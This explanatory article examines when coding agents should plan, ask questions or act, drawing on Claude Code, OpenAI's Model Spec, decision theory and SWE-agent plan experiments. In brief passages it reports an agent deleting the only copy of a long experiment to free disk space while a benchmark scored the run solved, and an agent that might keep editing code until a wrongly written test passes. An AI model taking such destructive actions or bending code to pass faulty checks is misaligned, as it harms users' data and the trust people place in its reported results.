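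The remedy was to record every decision in an architecture decision record (ADR), a short file that gives the context of one design choice, the choice itself and its consequences. Takeuchi never used plan mode while building an app for tracking paid subscriptions, and ended with eight ADRs on matters such as the data model, notifications and testing. Claude Code referred to them during implementation.

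Partway through the interview, Takeuchi noticed that the app only had "active" and "cancelled" states, though a subscription can also be on hold, as when a gym membership is suspended for two months. Takeuchi thinks that in plan mode the request would have ended at "add a paused state". With grill-me, the agent also asked what counts as paused, whether paused items belong in the monthly total, whether the app should send reminders about them, where they appear on screen, whether to store a restart date, and whether the app should reactivate them automatically. Takeuchi decided against automatic reactivation, since users might think they were paying again.

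The same treatment might produce this record for the cache: "Context: two servers share the load, and shop assistants read prices to customers. Decision: Redis, 60-second expiry, product endpoints only. Consequences: a price can be a minute out of date, and Redis needs monitoring." When another developer later asks an agent to speed up the account pages, the agent can see from the record that the team left them out on purpose.

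The design interview took about 20 questions and 40 minutes. That may be reasonable for a new app, but it is a lot for a cache that touches five files. Takeuchi adds that team members would answer the same questions differently and produce conflicting architecture decision records (ADRs) unless they already shared a direction. He also says that ADRs keep the work moving in a consistent direction but don't guarantee good code. ADRs also go out of date, so Takeuchi wrote another skill that keeps one current version of each record in a folder and moves superseded ones to an archive.

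This is one developer's experience with one small app, and it combines two changes, the records and the interview. Takeuchi most valued that new work stayed consistent with old decisions. That consistency comes from the records, which a team could keep just as well while using plan mode. The interview produced the questions about the paused state and slowed the pace, which made Takeuchi choose between options instead of approving a finished document.

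### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their agents

OpenAI's general rule is to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Under the October 2025 text of the *Model Spec*, the model should first look for missing information in files or other trusted sources and ask only if uncertainty remains. It should replace trivial questions with stated assumptions that the user can correct. It should usually make an attempt and mention what further information would help, unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too ambiguous. OpenAI has updated the document twice since then and announced no change to this guidance, though it mentioned small edits both times.

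In the cache example, the agent would search the project for Redis before asking about it, state its assumption of 60 seconds, and ask about anything that might expose private data.

The rule also depends on whether the request implies the action. If an action is logically necessary, the model says what it will do and goes ahead. If it goes beyond what the request clearly implies, the model asks for confirmation. When asked to cache the product endpoints, for example, the model would say it is editing them and go ahead, but it would ask before signing up for a paid Redis service.

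This guidance has the lowest authority of any instructions in the *Model Spec*, so a developer or user can override it, even by implication. OpenAI overrides it in the Codex prompt, which instructs the model to make reasonable assumptions, deliver working code and not only a plan, and avoid ending its turn with clarifying questions "unless truly blocked". OpenAI tuned this prompt partly on internal tests for a bias towards action, and warns that more clarification may be desirable in actual use. A developer who copies the prompt into a product also copies its preference for assumptions over questions. In Codex's plan mode, by contrast, the instructions call for many questions, as long as each one matters to the plan and can't be answered by reading the code.

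The newer guidance for GPT-6.2 is similar to the Codex prompt but lists when to stop. OpenAI's suggested prompt allows a question if the scope changes significantly, if the model can't proceed, if the user has to resolve a decision, or before an irreversible or destructive action. OpenAI offers this prompt because GPT-6.2 Astra may otherwise propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. The phrase "decision that the user needs to resolve" leaves plenty of room for judgement. For example, choosing between Redis and in-process memory could be such a decision for one team and a routine detail for another.

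The *Model Spec* also requires an agent to work within an agreed scope of autonomy, and developers can't override this rule because it has the highest level of authority. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. OpenAI wants the scope recorded in a semi-structured form, with fields such as permitted tools and maximum cost, so that software can check and enforce it. For the cache, a scope could rule out new paid services and changes to the account endpoints. Approving a plan in Claude Code doesn't set such limits on its own. OpenAI also warns against making the scope so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, since they may then start confirming everything out of habit.

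All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually writes the Spec to describe how it wants its models to behave up to three months ahead, and that training can fall short of this.

Anthropic's advice to users about when to plan is less consistent. *Best practices* recommends plan mode when the user is unsure of the approach, when the change affects several files, or when the code is unfamiliar, and suggests skipping the plan if one sentence could describe the finished change. By that test, a typo needs no plan and the cache does. But the course lesson *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* has engineers begin their sessions in plan mode, hand over an approved specification and let Claude interview them. The course is about a team process that starts with a design stage, so small fixes may never go through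 it.

### Auto mode and the question tool

Claude Code's auto mode discourages clarifying questions, which seems to conflict with the rule that only the user can answer questions asked through the question tool. That rule applies even in the mode that bypasses permission checks.

The nudge affects the model before it decides whether to ask, while the rule affects the harness after the model has called the tool.

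It makes sense to treat questions differently from commands, because the second model can check a command for harm and scope, but only the user knows how old a price is allowed to be. If the second model answered that question anyway, the agent would receive a guess that looked like the user's decision, which is worse than an assumption the agent labels as its own.

If a user starts a long run in auto mode and walks away, the agent may still ask a question early on and wait until the user returns, or it may follow the nudge and build on an assumption. An asynchronous question tool like the one OpenAI describes would reduce the waiting.

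Anthropic says that, despite the nudge, Claude still asks questions when the user's prompt or a skill explicitly relies on them. Grill-me is such a skill, so an interview should work in auto mode, and so should a line such as "ask me before you decide how long to keep prices". Anthropic also offers a "Proactive" output style, which encourages more autonomous behaviour but keeps the permission prompts. Someone who wants to approve each command but not discuss the design can use that style in Manual mode. A user who wants to be asked about prices but not about test commands has to request those questions in the prompt.

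### Separate mode or inline plan

The main argument for a separate mode is that it can keep the agent from editing code until the user approves the plan. In *How I Use Claude Code*, Tane (2026), after about nine months with the tool, never lets Claude write code before reviewing and approving a written plan. Tane credits this rule with preventing wasted effort and keeping the developer in control. An inline plan can't guarantee that review, since the agent may have edited three files by the time the user finishes reading. If the harness blocks edits, the user can spend an hour on the plan or send it to a colleague, and the agent won't change the code in the meantime.

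A plan mode also lets the user focus on judging the approach, without having to watch for edits at the same time. Anthropic says in its course that without a written plan, a team's reviewer first sees the work when the change is finished, and by then rework is slow.

Takeuchi's experience weakens this argument, though. The harness made the agent wait for approval, but Takeuchi still approved plans without much thought, so an enforced stop doesn't ensure that the user reads the plan. Tane's rule also depends more on discipline than on plan mode. Tane lists occasional use of plan mode among the common habits that fail on non-trivial tasks.

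Inline planning avoids the delay of a compulsory stop before every request. Most requests are smaller than the cache request, and stopping for each one would soon feel like a formality. Some plans also can't be good until the work has begun. Scarlett had to migrate an app after eight months away from it. The code was in two repositories, and Scarlett no longer remembered which one handled what. Writing a plan file "would have been guessing", so Scarlett had goose analyse and explain both projects, deliberately limited each request, and let the checklist form once the scope was clear. This took more exchanges than an upfront plan would have. For a more familiar kind of migration, from one web framework to another, Scarlett did use goose's plan mode. Goose produced an 11-phase plan and carried out the phases in order, saving the work to version control after each.

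Scarlett and Anthropic both have the agent explore first, though Scarlett's choice looks like the opposite of Anthropic's advice to plan when the code is unfamiliar. Scarlett objects to writing a plan before anyone has looked at the code. In Anthropic's workflow, the agent reads the code before it writes the plan, so the plan doesn't rest on the user's memory. They differ on whether a formal approval should follow the exploration.

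For the cache, the right method could vary by decision. A stated assumption is enough for the expiry time, which is easy to change. Redis affects most of the code and adds a service that someone has to run, so the agent should ask a question or present a comparison before the first edit. The list of endpoints needs the strictest requirement to stop, because a mistake there can show one customer's data to another, and an agent that has overlooked the risk won't think to ask about it.

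## Theory: when a pause before acting is worth its cost

Whether the agent should stop before it builds the cache depends on what a mistake would cost and how likely the stop is to prevent it. A simple cost model uses four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the agent's default approach is wrong.
- *r* is the chance that someone who reads the plan notices.
- *W* is the cost if the error surfaces only after the work.
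- *c* is the cost of reading the plan and waiting for approval.

If the agent goes straight ahead, the expected loss is *p* × *W*. If it stops for approval, the user always pays *c*, and also pays *W* when the approach is wrong and the reader misses it. The expected loss is then *c* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *W*. Subtracting one from the other shows that plan approval pays when

*p* × *r* × *W* > *c*.

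*W* includes more than the agent's rewriting of the code, which may be the shortest part. If the cache is in the wrong place, someone also has to notice the odd prices, trace them to the cache, explain the problem to the agent and review the work again.

The numbers below are illustrative. They are in minutes, with *c* = 6 throughout.

| Situation | *p* | *r* | *W* | *p* × *r* × *W* | Better choice |
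|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request, attentive reader | 0.3 | 0.6 | 90 | 16.2 | Pause |
| The agent is probably right | 0.05 | 0.6 | 90 | 2.7 | Proceed |
| Unclear request, inattentive reader | 0.3 | 0.2 | 90 | 5.4 | Proceed |
| Unclear request, cheap rework | 0.3 | 0.6 | 15 | 2.7 | Proceed |
| Error unlikely but hard to undo | 0.01 | 0.6 | 2,000 | 12 | Pause |

If only one number in the first row changes, the pause stops being worthwhile when *p* falls below 11%, *r* below 22% or *W* below about 33 minutes. Some developers also argue against plan modes in general on the grounds that rework takes little time.

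The wait for a reply can also change whether a pause is worthwhile. If the user is at lunch and needs the result by the time they return, *c* might be 60 minutes, and a pause would not be worthwhile in any row of the table. Many people would still want one in the last row, because a 1% chance of losing 33 hours can worry them more than the average loss suggests.

A reader's approval of a plan is imperfect evidence of whether the plan is right. *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, gives a similar example, in which an economist predicts a rising market in 80% of the cases where it does rise, but also in 15% of the cases where it stays flat. The course uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each state of the market is, given the forecast.

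The same calculation shows how much an approval should reassure the user. Suppose that 30% of plans are wrong and that the reader objects to 10% of sound plans. If the reader catches 60% of the wrong plans, an approved plan still has a 16% chance of being wrong. If the reader catches only 20%, the chance is 28%, only slightly below the 30% before review.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Software designers faced this choice long before coding agents existed. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

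Horvitz assigned a utility to each combination of what the system does and what the user wants. Let *g* be the probability, given the evidence, that the user has the goal in question. If *U_wanted* is the utility of acting when the user has that goal, and *U_unwanted* the utility of acting when they don't, the expected utility of acting is

*g* × *U_wanted* + (1 − *g*) × *U_unwanted*.

Doing nothing and asking have equations of the same form. Each is a straight line when plotted against *g*, and the system should choose the option whose line is highest at the current *g*. Asking is usually better than an unwanted action but worse than doing what the user wanted, so it tends to be best at middle values of *g*. This gives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting.

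For the cache, the agent might consider adding Redis monitoring that nobody requested. Suppose the user would lose 30 minutes reviewing and removing the monitoring if they didn't want it, 20 minutes later on if they wanted it and the agent left it out, and 3 minutes if the agent asked. The agent should then leave it out if the chance that the user wants it is below 15%, add it if the chance is above 90%, and ask in between. If the user is concentrating on something else and would lose 12 minutes to an interruption, the middle range disappears, and the agent should add the monitoring above 60% and leave it out below that.

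Horvitz included the user's attention in the calculation. LookOut delayed its offers according to how long people usually spent reading a message of that length. If the user didn't reply to a question, LookOut withdrew it after a while, waiting longer when the user was more likely to want help. Claude Code's question tool is less flexible because it needs an answer in every permission mode.

Horvitz also recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when the user's goal is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the right week. Similarly, a coding agent that is unsure whether the account pages are safe to cache can reduce *W* without asking a question by caching only the public product pages and telling the user what it left out.

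### The value of one question

A coding agent could ask about dozens of details, so it also has to decide which questions are worth the user's time. Decision theorists call the expected benefit of an answer the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. Let *θ* stand for what the user really wants, *b(θ)* for the agent's beliefs about it, and *U(θ,a)* for how good action *a* would be. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

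*V(b) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ,a)*.

After a question *q* and an answer *y*, the agent has new beliefs *b_y* and may choose a different action. The value of the question is the average result over the possible answers, minus the value of acting now:

*VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y|q,b) V(b_y) − V(b)*.

The agent should ask a question if the expected value of the answer is greater than the cost of asking. If several questions qualify, it should ask the one with the largest difference between the two.

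Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the team wants Redis and a 30% chance that it wants the cache in each server's memory, and that the wrong choice would waste 90 minutes. Choosing Redis without asking would waste 27 minutes on average. A reliable answer would prevent that, so the agent should spend two minutes asking. For the expiry time, suppose there is a 20% chance that 60 seconds is too long, and that changing it later takes five minutes. An answer would save one minute on average, less than the question would take, so the agent should choose 60 seconds and say so.

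The question about Redis is worth 27 minutes, while approval of a plan with the same 30% chance of error is worth 16.2 minutes (first row of the table). The question is worth more because it shows the user the uncertain point, which a reader of the plan has to spot without help.

A question is worth nothing if the agent would write the same code whatever the answer. If company policy rules out new services, for example, the agent doesn't need to know whether the user likes Redis. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that turns each task into an optimization problem so that a solver can calculate how much worse the plan might be if the agent never learns a particular fact. The benchmark includes control cases, called twins, in which the hidden fact doesn't change the plan.

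#### Uncertainty and value

The most uncertain detail isn't always the one to ask about. Ronald Howard showed this in *Information Value Theory* (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). In his example, a company is bidding for a contract. Its cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and its rivals' lowest bid anywhere between 0 and 2. Without further information, its best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96.

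Howard then asked what the company should pay a clairvoyant who could reveal either number. Knowing its own cost is worth 1/96. Knowing the rivals' lowest bid is worth 27/96, though its range is only twice as wide, because the company can use that bid to decide whether it wins the contract. Knowing its own cost only helps it avoid a bad contract. No real source of information can be worth more than the clairvoyant, so Howard's method gives an upper limit on how much research to do or how much of a user's time to take.

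Knowing both numbers is worth 29/96, more than the sum of their separate values. Answers about the cache can also be worth more together. A list of the slow endpoints is of limited use without a list of those that return private data, but with both lists the agent can choose what to cache. A method that scores questions one at a time will undervalue such pairs.

Some agents ask whenever their confidence is below a fixed threshold. Dong and colleagues argue that this ignores what is at stake. They tested a method that accounts for the stakes by mixing a game of guessing animals, where a correct answer earned 1 point, with medical diagnosis, where it earned 10. With a small penalty per question, their method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed threshold. Across all their tasks and question penalties, it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. A coding agent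 also ignores the stakes if it needs the same confidence to name a variable as to delete a database table.

#### Corrections after the fact

The user can also correct the agent after it acts. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that estimates the value of asking and the value of acting, including anything it would learn from a correction. It asks only if asking has the higher value. In tests on ambiguous factual questions with a small Llama model, theirs was the only method that asked fewer questions and needed less clarification in total when the simulated user could sometimes correct a wrong answer.

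This supports setting the expiry time without asking first, since the user can type "make it five seconds" just as quickly afterwards. But the user has to notice that the time is wrong. The simulated user knew the right answer and checked for it, but someone who receives a working cache may not look at the expiry time.

### Which move fits which situation

The four moves open to the agent before its first edit suit different values of these quantities.

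| Situation | Move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is probably right, or a mistake is visible and cheap to fix | State the assumption and proceed | The expected saving is less than the cost of an interruption |
| One missing fact, known to the user, would change the work | Ask a clarifying question | The answer removes most of the risk for a few seconds of reading |
| The user has to choose but doesn't yet know the consequences | Lay out the tradeoff | A longer message costs more to read but gets a better-informed answer |
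| Many choices depend on each other, or the agent may have overlooked something | Present a plan | One review covers several possible errors, including some the agent didn't know to ask about |

A plan can be worth reading even when none of its decisions would justify a pause by itself. In the second row of the cost table, a 5% chance of error justified only 2.7 minutes of review, and the review took 6. If a plan contains five such independent decisions, and a mistake in any of them spoils the work, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. With *r* = 0.6 and *W* = 90, that justifies about 12 minutes of review. Asking five separate questions would take longer than reading one short plan, and most of the answers would only confirm what the agent already intended.

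The best place to pause before damage that is hard to undo depends on when the danger becomes visible. An agent that intends to migrate the product table can include that step in its plan. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. The benchmark scored the run as solved. As with the emptied Redis store, no plan would have listed that step, so *r* for a plan review would have been close to zero. A permission prompt had a better chance of preventing the loss.

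### Twenty decisions at 80% accuracy

A popular argument for planning starts from a feature that requires 20 decisions. If the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, the chance that it gets them all right is

0.8^20 ≈ 0.0115,

or about 1%. Someone should therefore check the plan before the agent starts.

The arithmetic doesn't hold for coding agents, because one wrong decision makes the next more likely and some wrong decisions get fixed. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 agent runs, most of them on software and terminal tasks, and found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong.

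For a given average accuracy, this concentrates the errors in fewer runs. If the agent still gets 80% of its decisions right on average, but is 12 times as likely to err after a wrong decision as after a correct one, its error rate is 6.25% after a correct decision and 75% after a wrong one. The chance of 20 correct decisions in a row is then 0.8 × 0.9375^19, or about 23%.

Correction makes an even larger difference. If tests and error messages lead the agent to fix four out of five wrong decisions, only 4% of decisions stay wrong. Even with independent errors, the chance of success is then 0.96^20, or 44%. The agents in Rahman and colleagues' data did worse. After a first mistake, they solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the error. Software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because the environment exposed them.

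Results on tasks of different lengths also contradict simple compounding. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew an earlier proposal that agents have a constant chance of failing per unit of task length, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. The curve's parameter *k* equals 1 when the rate is constant, and is about 0.6 for most agents. On a task four times as long as an agent's 50% horizon, a constant rate implies a 6% chance of success, while *k* = 0.6 gives about 20%. On a task a quarter as long as the horizon, the new curve gives 74% instead of 84%. Ord cautions that another curve fits slightly better, and that the two differ greatly for very short and very long tasks.

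Even if the 1% figure were right, it would be a poor argument for approving plans. Suppose the plan shows five of the 20 decisions and the reader corrects 60% of the wrong ones. Accuracy on those five rises from 80% to 92%, but the other 15 stay at 80%, so the chance of getting all 20 right rises only from about 1% to about 2%.

A better argument for planning is that agents correct some errors much more easily than others. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a survival game, most agents eventually recovered from explicit problems such as hunger or a rejected building site. They did worse at preparing for later stages and remembering details when no error message prompted them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, finds that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. More capable models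 don't necessarily correct a larger share of their own errors. In one comparison, a model with 66% accuracy corrected 26.8% of its errors, while one with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7%.

Agents may also ignore feedback they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The original fault typically appeared less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy, so restoring the agent to an earlier state would only have repeated it. A language model annotated the runs. The sample contained no successful runs, so these figures can't measure how often agents recover.

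The agent's tests will usually catch a missing import in the caching code, but they won't catch a 60-second expiry that should have been five seconds, because the agent writes the tests from the same assumption. The *p* in the cost model should therefore mainly cover mistakes about what the user wants and about the design. Bugs that the agent's own tests will catch have a small *W* and add little reason to pause.

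### What the cost model leaves out

The agent has to estimate *p* itself, which is harder for a coding agent than it was for LookOut. LookOut estimated one probability with a classifier trained on about 1,000 emails, while a coding agent faces new kinds of decisions in every project. It may also be worst at judging *p* when it has misunderstood the request, because if it is confident in its misreading, it has no reason to ask.

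Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents generally asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. They suggest that the models use the extra effort to improve their answer instead of considering whether they need more information. Their own method has limits, since it looks only one question ahead and they tested it with simulated users.

Interruptions also take up time that is easy to leave out of *c*. A plan that takes three minutes to read may set the user back another ten if they lose track of a difficult bug. The cost model also treats each pause as separate, but *r* probably falls as pauses become more frequent. If a user has to approve a plan for every typo and their *r* drops from 0.6 to 0.2, the review in the first row of the table falls in value from 16.2 minutes to 5.4. The unnecessary pauses then take up the user's time and also make an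 important review less useful. Experiments with human reviewers can measure *r*, but a rate from one experiment may not apply to a tired user at the end of the day.

Some errors are invisible until the code exists. Under the caching plan, for example, the service will rarely find a stored answer if almost every request for a product uses a different combination of filters. A reader without traffic data is unlikely to notice this. With *p* = 0.3, *W* = 90 and *r* = 0.05, reading the plan is worth just over one minute. A trial on one endpoint might take 10 minutes and reveal the problem nine times out of ten, which makes it worth about 24 minutes before subtracting the time it takes.

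## Experiments that give an agent a plan, remove it or change it

In the cost model, plan approval is useful because a reader catches errors. A plan could also help even if nobody reads it, by making the agent less likely to make mistakes. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Plan to Action*. They ran SWE-agent, an open-source harness for fixing GitHub issues, 21,120 times with different plans in its system prompt, and recorded which issues it fixed and the steps it took.

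### The standard plan and its variants

SWE-agent's usual prompt divides the work into four phases:

- Navigation: search for and read the files relevant to the issue.
- Reproduction: write a new test that fails on the faulty code.
- Patch: edit the code to fix the bug.
- Validation: run the reproduction test again and write more tests to check the fix.

Suppose the issue is that a product page still shows the old price an hour after the price changed. The agent would find the caching code, write a test that changes a price and reads the page after the cache's expiry time has passed, fix the fault and rerun the test.

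This plan is much less specific than the caching plan, which named a Redis store and a 60-second expiry. The harness's developers wrote it once, for use on every issue, so it mentions no file, cause or design choice. It is also only text in the prompt, so nothing forces the agent to follow it. The experiments therefore measure the effect of a prescribed way of working and provide little evidence about whether a particular design is right.

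Liu and colleagues tested four models: GPT-5 mini, the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Devstral-small, a small coding model. Each model attempted all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified under eight settings, for a total of 16,000 runs. Most of the study's other runs repeat the standard plan or use SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of issues that models are less likely to have seen in training. With the standard plan, Devstral-small fixed 64.8% of the Verified issues, GPT-5 mini 56.3%, DeepSeek-R1 39.4% and DeepSeek-V3 38.4%.

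| Setting | Prescribed phases | Success compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | None | Lower for all four models, most of all for DeepSeek-R1 |
| No reproduction | Navigate, patch, validate | Lower for all four, again most for DeepSeek-R1 |
| No validation | Navigate, reproduce, patch | Much lower for GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, slightly lower for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added | Standard plan, with the project's own tests run at the start and end | Little change for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, lower for DeepSeek-V3, very low for DeepSeek-R1 |
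| Summary added | Standard plan, then a summary of the changes | Little change, except a large fall for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reordered | Navigate, patch, reproduce, validate | Moderately lower for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, about the same for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Reminders | Standard plan, repeated every five steps | Higher |

### Scoring how closely a run follows the plan

To compare a run with its plan, Liu and colleagues label each action with its phase. Let *Φ* be the set of phases in the plan and *S* the set of phases that occur in the run. They then calculate three measures, each at most 1:

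- Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur at all, |*Φ* ∩ *S*| / |*Φ*|.
- Order is the share of planned phases that first occur in the right sequence. It takes the step at which each phase first appears, finds the longest series of those numbers that rises in plan order, and divides its length by |*Φ*|.
- Fidelity is |*Φ*| / |*Φ* ∪ *S*|, which falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't include.

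The overall plan compliance score is their geometric mean:

(coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

In one failed run, the agent wrote and rewrote a reproduction test for four steps before it looked at the code. Navigation first appears at step 5, reproduction at step 1, patching at step 8 and validation at step 10. All four phases occur, so coverage is 1. The longest rising series (1, 8, 10) contains three of these four step numbers, so order is 3/4. If the run contains no work outside the plan, fidelity is 1 and the score is 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91.

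In the other run, the agent read files for three steps, edited the code and submitted the change without testing it. Coverage is 2/4. Order is also 2/4, because the formula divides by the number of planned phases, not the number that occurred. Fidelity is again 1, so the score is 0.25^(1/3), or about 0.63.

Skipping a phase therefore lowers the score twice, while doing one early lowers it only slightly. The score also doesn't measure how well the agent does the work. A useless reproduction test earns the same credit as a good one, and useful extra work lowers the score. Devstral-small covered the plan almost perfectly, but its fidelity averaged about 0.8, the score a run gets for adding one kind of work that isn't in the plan. Like GPT-5 mini, it often ran the project's existing tests as well as writing its own, a practice that Liu and colleagues recommend.

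Runs that fixed the issue were significantly more compliant with the plan than failed ones for Devstral-small (0.92 against 0.90) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.76 against 0.72), but not for the other two models. Even for those two, following the plan may not have produced the fix. An agent that never finds the bug never reaches validation, so its failure can lower its compliance score. The experiments that change the plan are better evidence of the plan's effect.

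### Removing the plan, or one phase of it

When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small fixed only slightly fewer issues. Both still followed most of the workflow, so they had evidently learned much of it in training. GPT-5 mini did often skip reproducing the issue, though. Without a plan, the DeepSeek models mostly went straight from reading code to patching it, and the number of issues they fixed fell more. Most of the issues that agents fixed only with the plan were of medium difficulty.

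Agents did worse with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. When the plan left out reproduction, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small fixed notably fewer issues. GPT-5 mini also submitted wrong patches when the plan left out validation, which would otherwise have led it to catch and improve them.

This seems to be because the models treat an incomplete plan partly as an instruction to skip whatever it leaves out. Both models reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only reproduction. Similarly, if a user approves a caching plan that lists the Redis client, the three endpoints and the expiry time but no tests, an agent that would normally have written tests might leave them out.

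DeepSeek-R1's results are probably the weakest support for this, though they look like the strongest. When the plan left out reproduction, the model wrote tool calls in plain text instead of the required format on 349 issues, and SWE-agent ended the runs after repeated errors. The same thing happened on 413 issues when the only change was a request to summarise the work at the end, which can't send the agent to the wrong file. Small edits to the prompt seem to have disrupted DeepSeek-R1's tool use, so its losses are weak evidence about planning.

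### Issues that agents fixed only without a plan

Every model also fixed some issues without a plan that it had failed to fix with one: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. Much of this is chance, since the same agent can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which the scores from ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified spread by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Liu and colleagues repeated the runs with the standard plan and kept only the issues with stable results. Among these, the number fixed only without a plan was 4 for GPT-5 mini, 16 for Devstral-small, 4 for DeepSeek-V3 and 7 for DeepSeek-R1.

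Reading these runs usually showed that the model had written an incorrect reproduction test, which the plan required before the patch, and had then kept changing the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote the correct patch.

In the example of the old price, the agent might write a test that expects the new price immediately after a change. If the cache is allowed to hold a price for 60 seconds, that test fails even on correct code. An agent that trusts the test could keep editing until it has removed the cache.

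Leaving reproduction out of the plan lowered success overall, so these results don't mean that agents should skip it. Liu and colleagues also suggest that some of the correct patches came from memory, since the models may have seen these public issues and their fixes in training. An agent can write a fix it remembers without a test, but it can't rely on memory in a company's private code.

GPT-5 mini skipped steps more sensibly. On easier issues, where the description often gave enough information to find the bug, it usually went straight from reading the code to patching it. Among its successful runs, coverage of the plan was 0.72 on easy issues and 0.85 on hard ones. The model followed more of the plan on the issues it was more likely to fail, which helps explain why its failed runs were slightly more compliant overall than its successful ones (0.77 against 0.75, not a statistically significant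 difference). On hard issues alone, the successful runs were more compliant than the failed ones (0.83 against 0.68), though there were few successful runs.

### Adding, moving and repeating phases

Telling agents in the plan to run a project's existing tests before starting didn't help, although doing so is ordinarily good practice. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small already ran those tests, and their results hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 did worse. Liu and colleagues think the long test output shifted its focus from the bug to setting up the test environment. Asking for a summary after the repair made little difference to any model except DeepSeek-R1.

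Adding an early step to a plan therefore seems riskier than adding a late one, because the early step's output stays in the context while the agent works on the remaining steps. Teams take on this risk when they write a standard plan for their agents and add to it after every incident.

When the plan moved reproduction to after the patch, Devstral-small largely ignored the change. Its order score on successful runs was 0.75, the score a run gets for keeping the usual order under the changed plan. DeepSeek-V3 followed the changed plan more often, and the number of issues it fixed rose from 191 to 196. That gain disappeared when Liu and colleagues counted only issues with stable results: its success rate on those went from 38.3% to 38%.

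Reminding the agent of its plan every five steps was the only change that helped. On a long run, file contents and error messages accumulate after the plan, and repeating it keeps it near the end of the context. Liu and colleagues report fewer plan violations and more fixes. On successful runs, however, the average compliance score changed little. It rose from 0.83 to 0.85 for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed the same for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small. On DeepSeek-R1's failed runs, it fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Reminders add little overhead and are worth trying, but these scores don't show that they work by making agents follow the plan much more closely.

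On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average. Agents gave up on reproduction tests early, and the DeepSeek models spent most of their runs alternating between reading and patching without reaching validation. Such a general workflow may offer too little help with a difficult bug.

The Pro results cover only 31 issues. The models fixed almost none of the others, so Liu and colleagues kept only the issues that at least one model had fixed with the standard plan. This makes the set unsuitable for comparing success between plans, because it leaves out any issue that agents could fix only with a different plan or without a plan.

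### Revising the plan during the run

A plan fixed at the start can't reflect what the agent discovers later. *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution* (Zhang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) introduces PMCoder, an agent that changes its plan according to a record of its own run. At the start, one model call divides the issue into sub-tasks and assigns each to a phase (exploration, hypothesis, implementation or verification). Simple rules then determine which phase the agent is in and update the plan.

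PMCoder uses the plan's current phase to decide how much old material from the record to show the model again, with a broad selection during exploration and a narrow one during editing. It also uses the record to detect when the agent is stuck, for example after six edits to the same file, 15 reads without an edit, or eight repetitions of one action. It then marks the sub-task as failed and adds recovery steps, such as restoring the edited files and restarting the fix from clean code. All of this reaches the model as advice attached to a tool result, which the model can ignore.

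On one Django bug, the agent found the faulty file both with and without PMCoder. Without PMCoder, the agent later decided that it wasn't allowed to modify Django's core classes and patched a different file. With PMCoder, the agent damaged the right file while editing it. A message then prompted the agent to restore the file and repeated the agent's earlier diagnosis, and the agent fixed the bug.

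Over three runs on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder-30B, PMCoder fixed an average of 167.3 of the 500 issues, compared with 142.3 for the same agent without the additions. The gain was 25 issues, or 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14.3 to 35.7 issues), and PMCoder's worst run fixed more issues than the baseline's best run.

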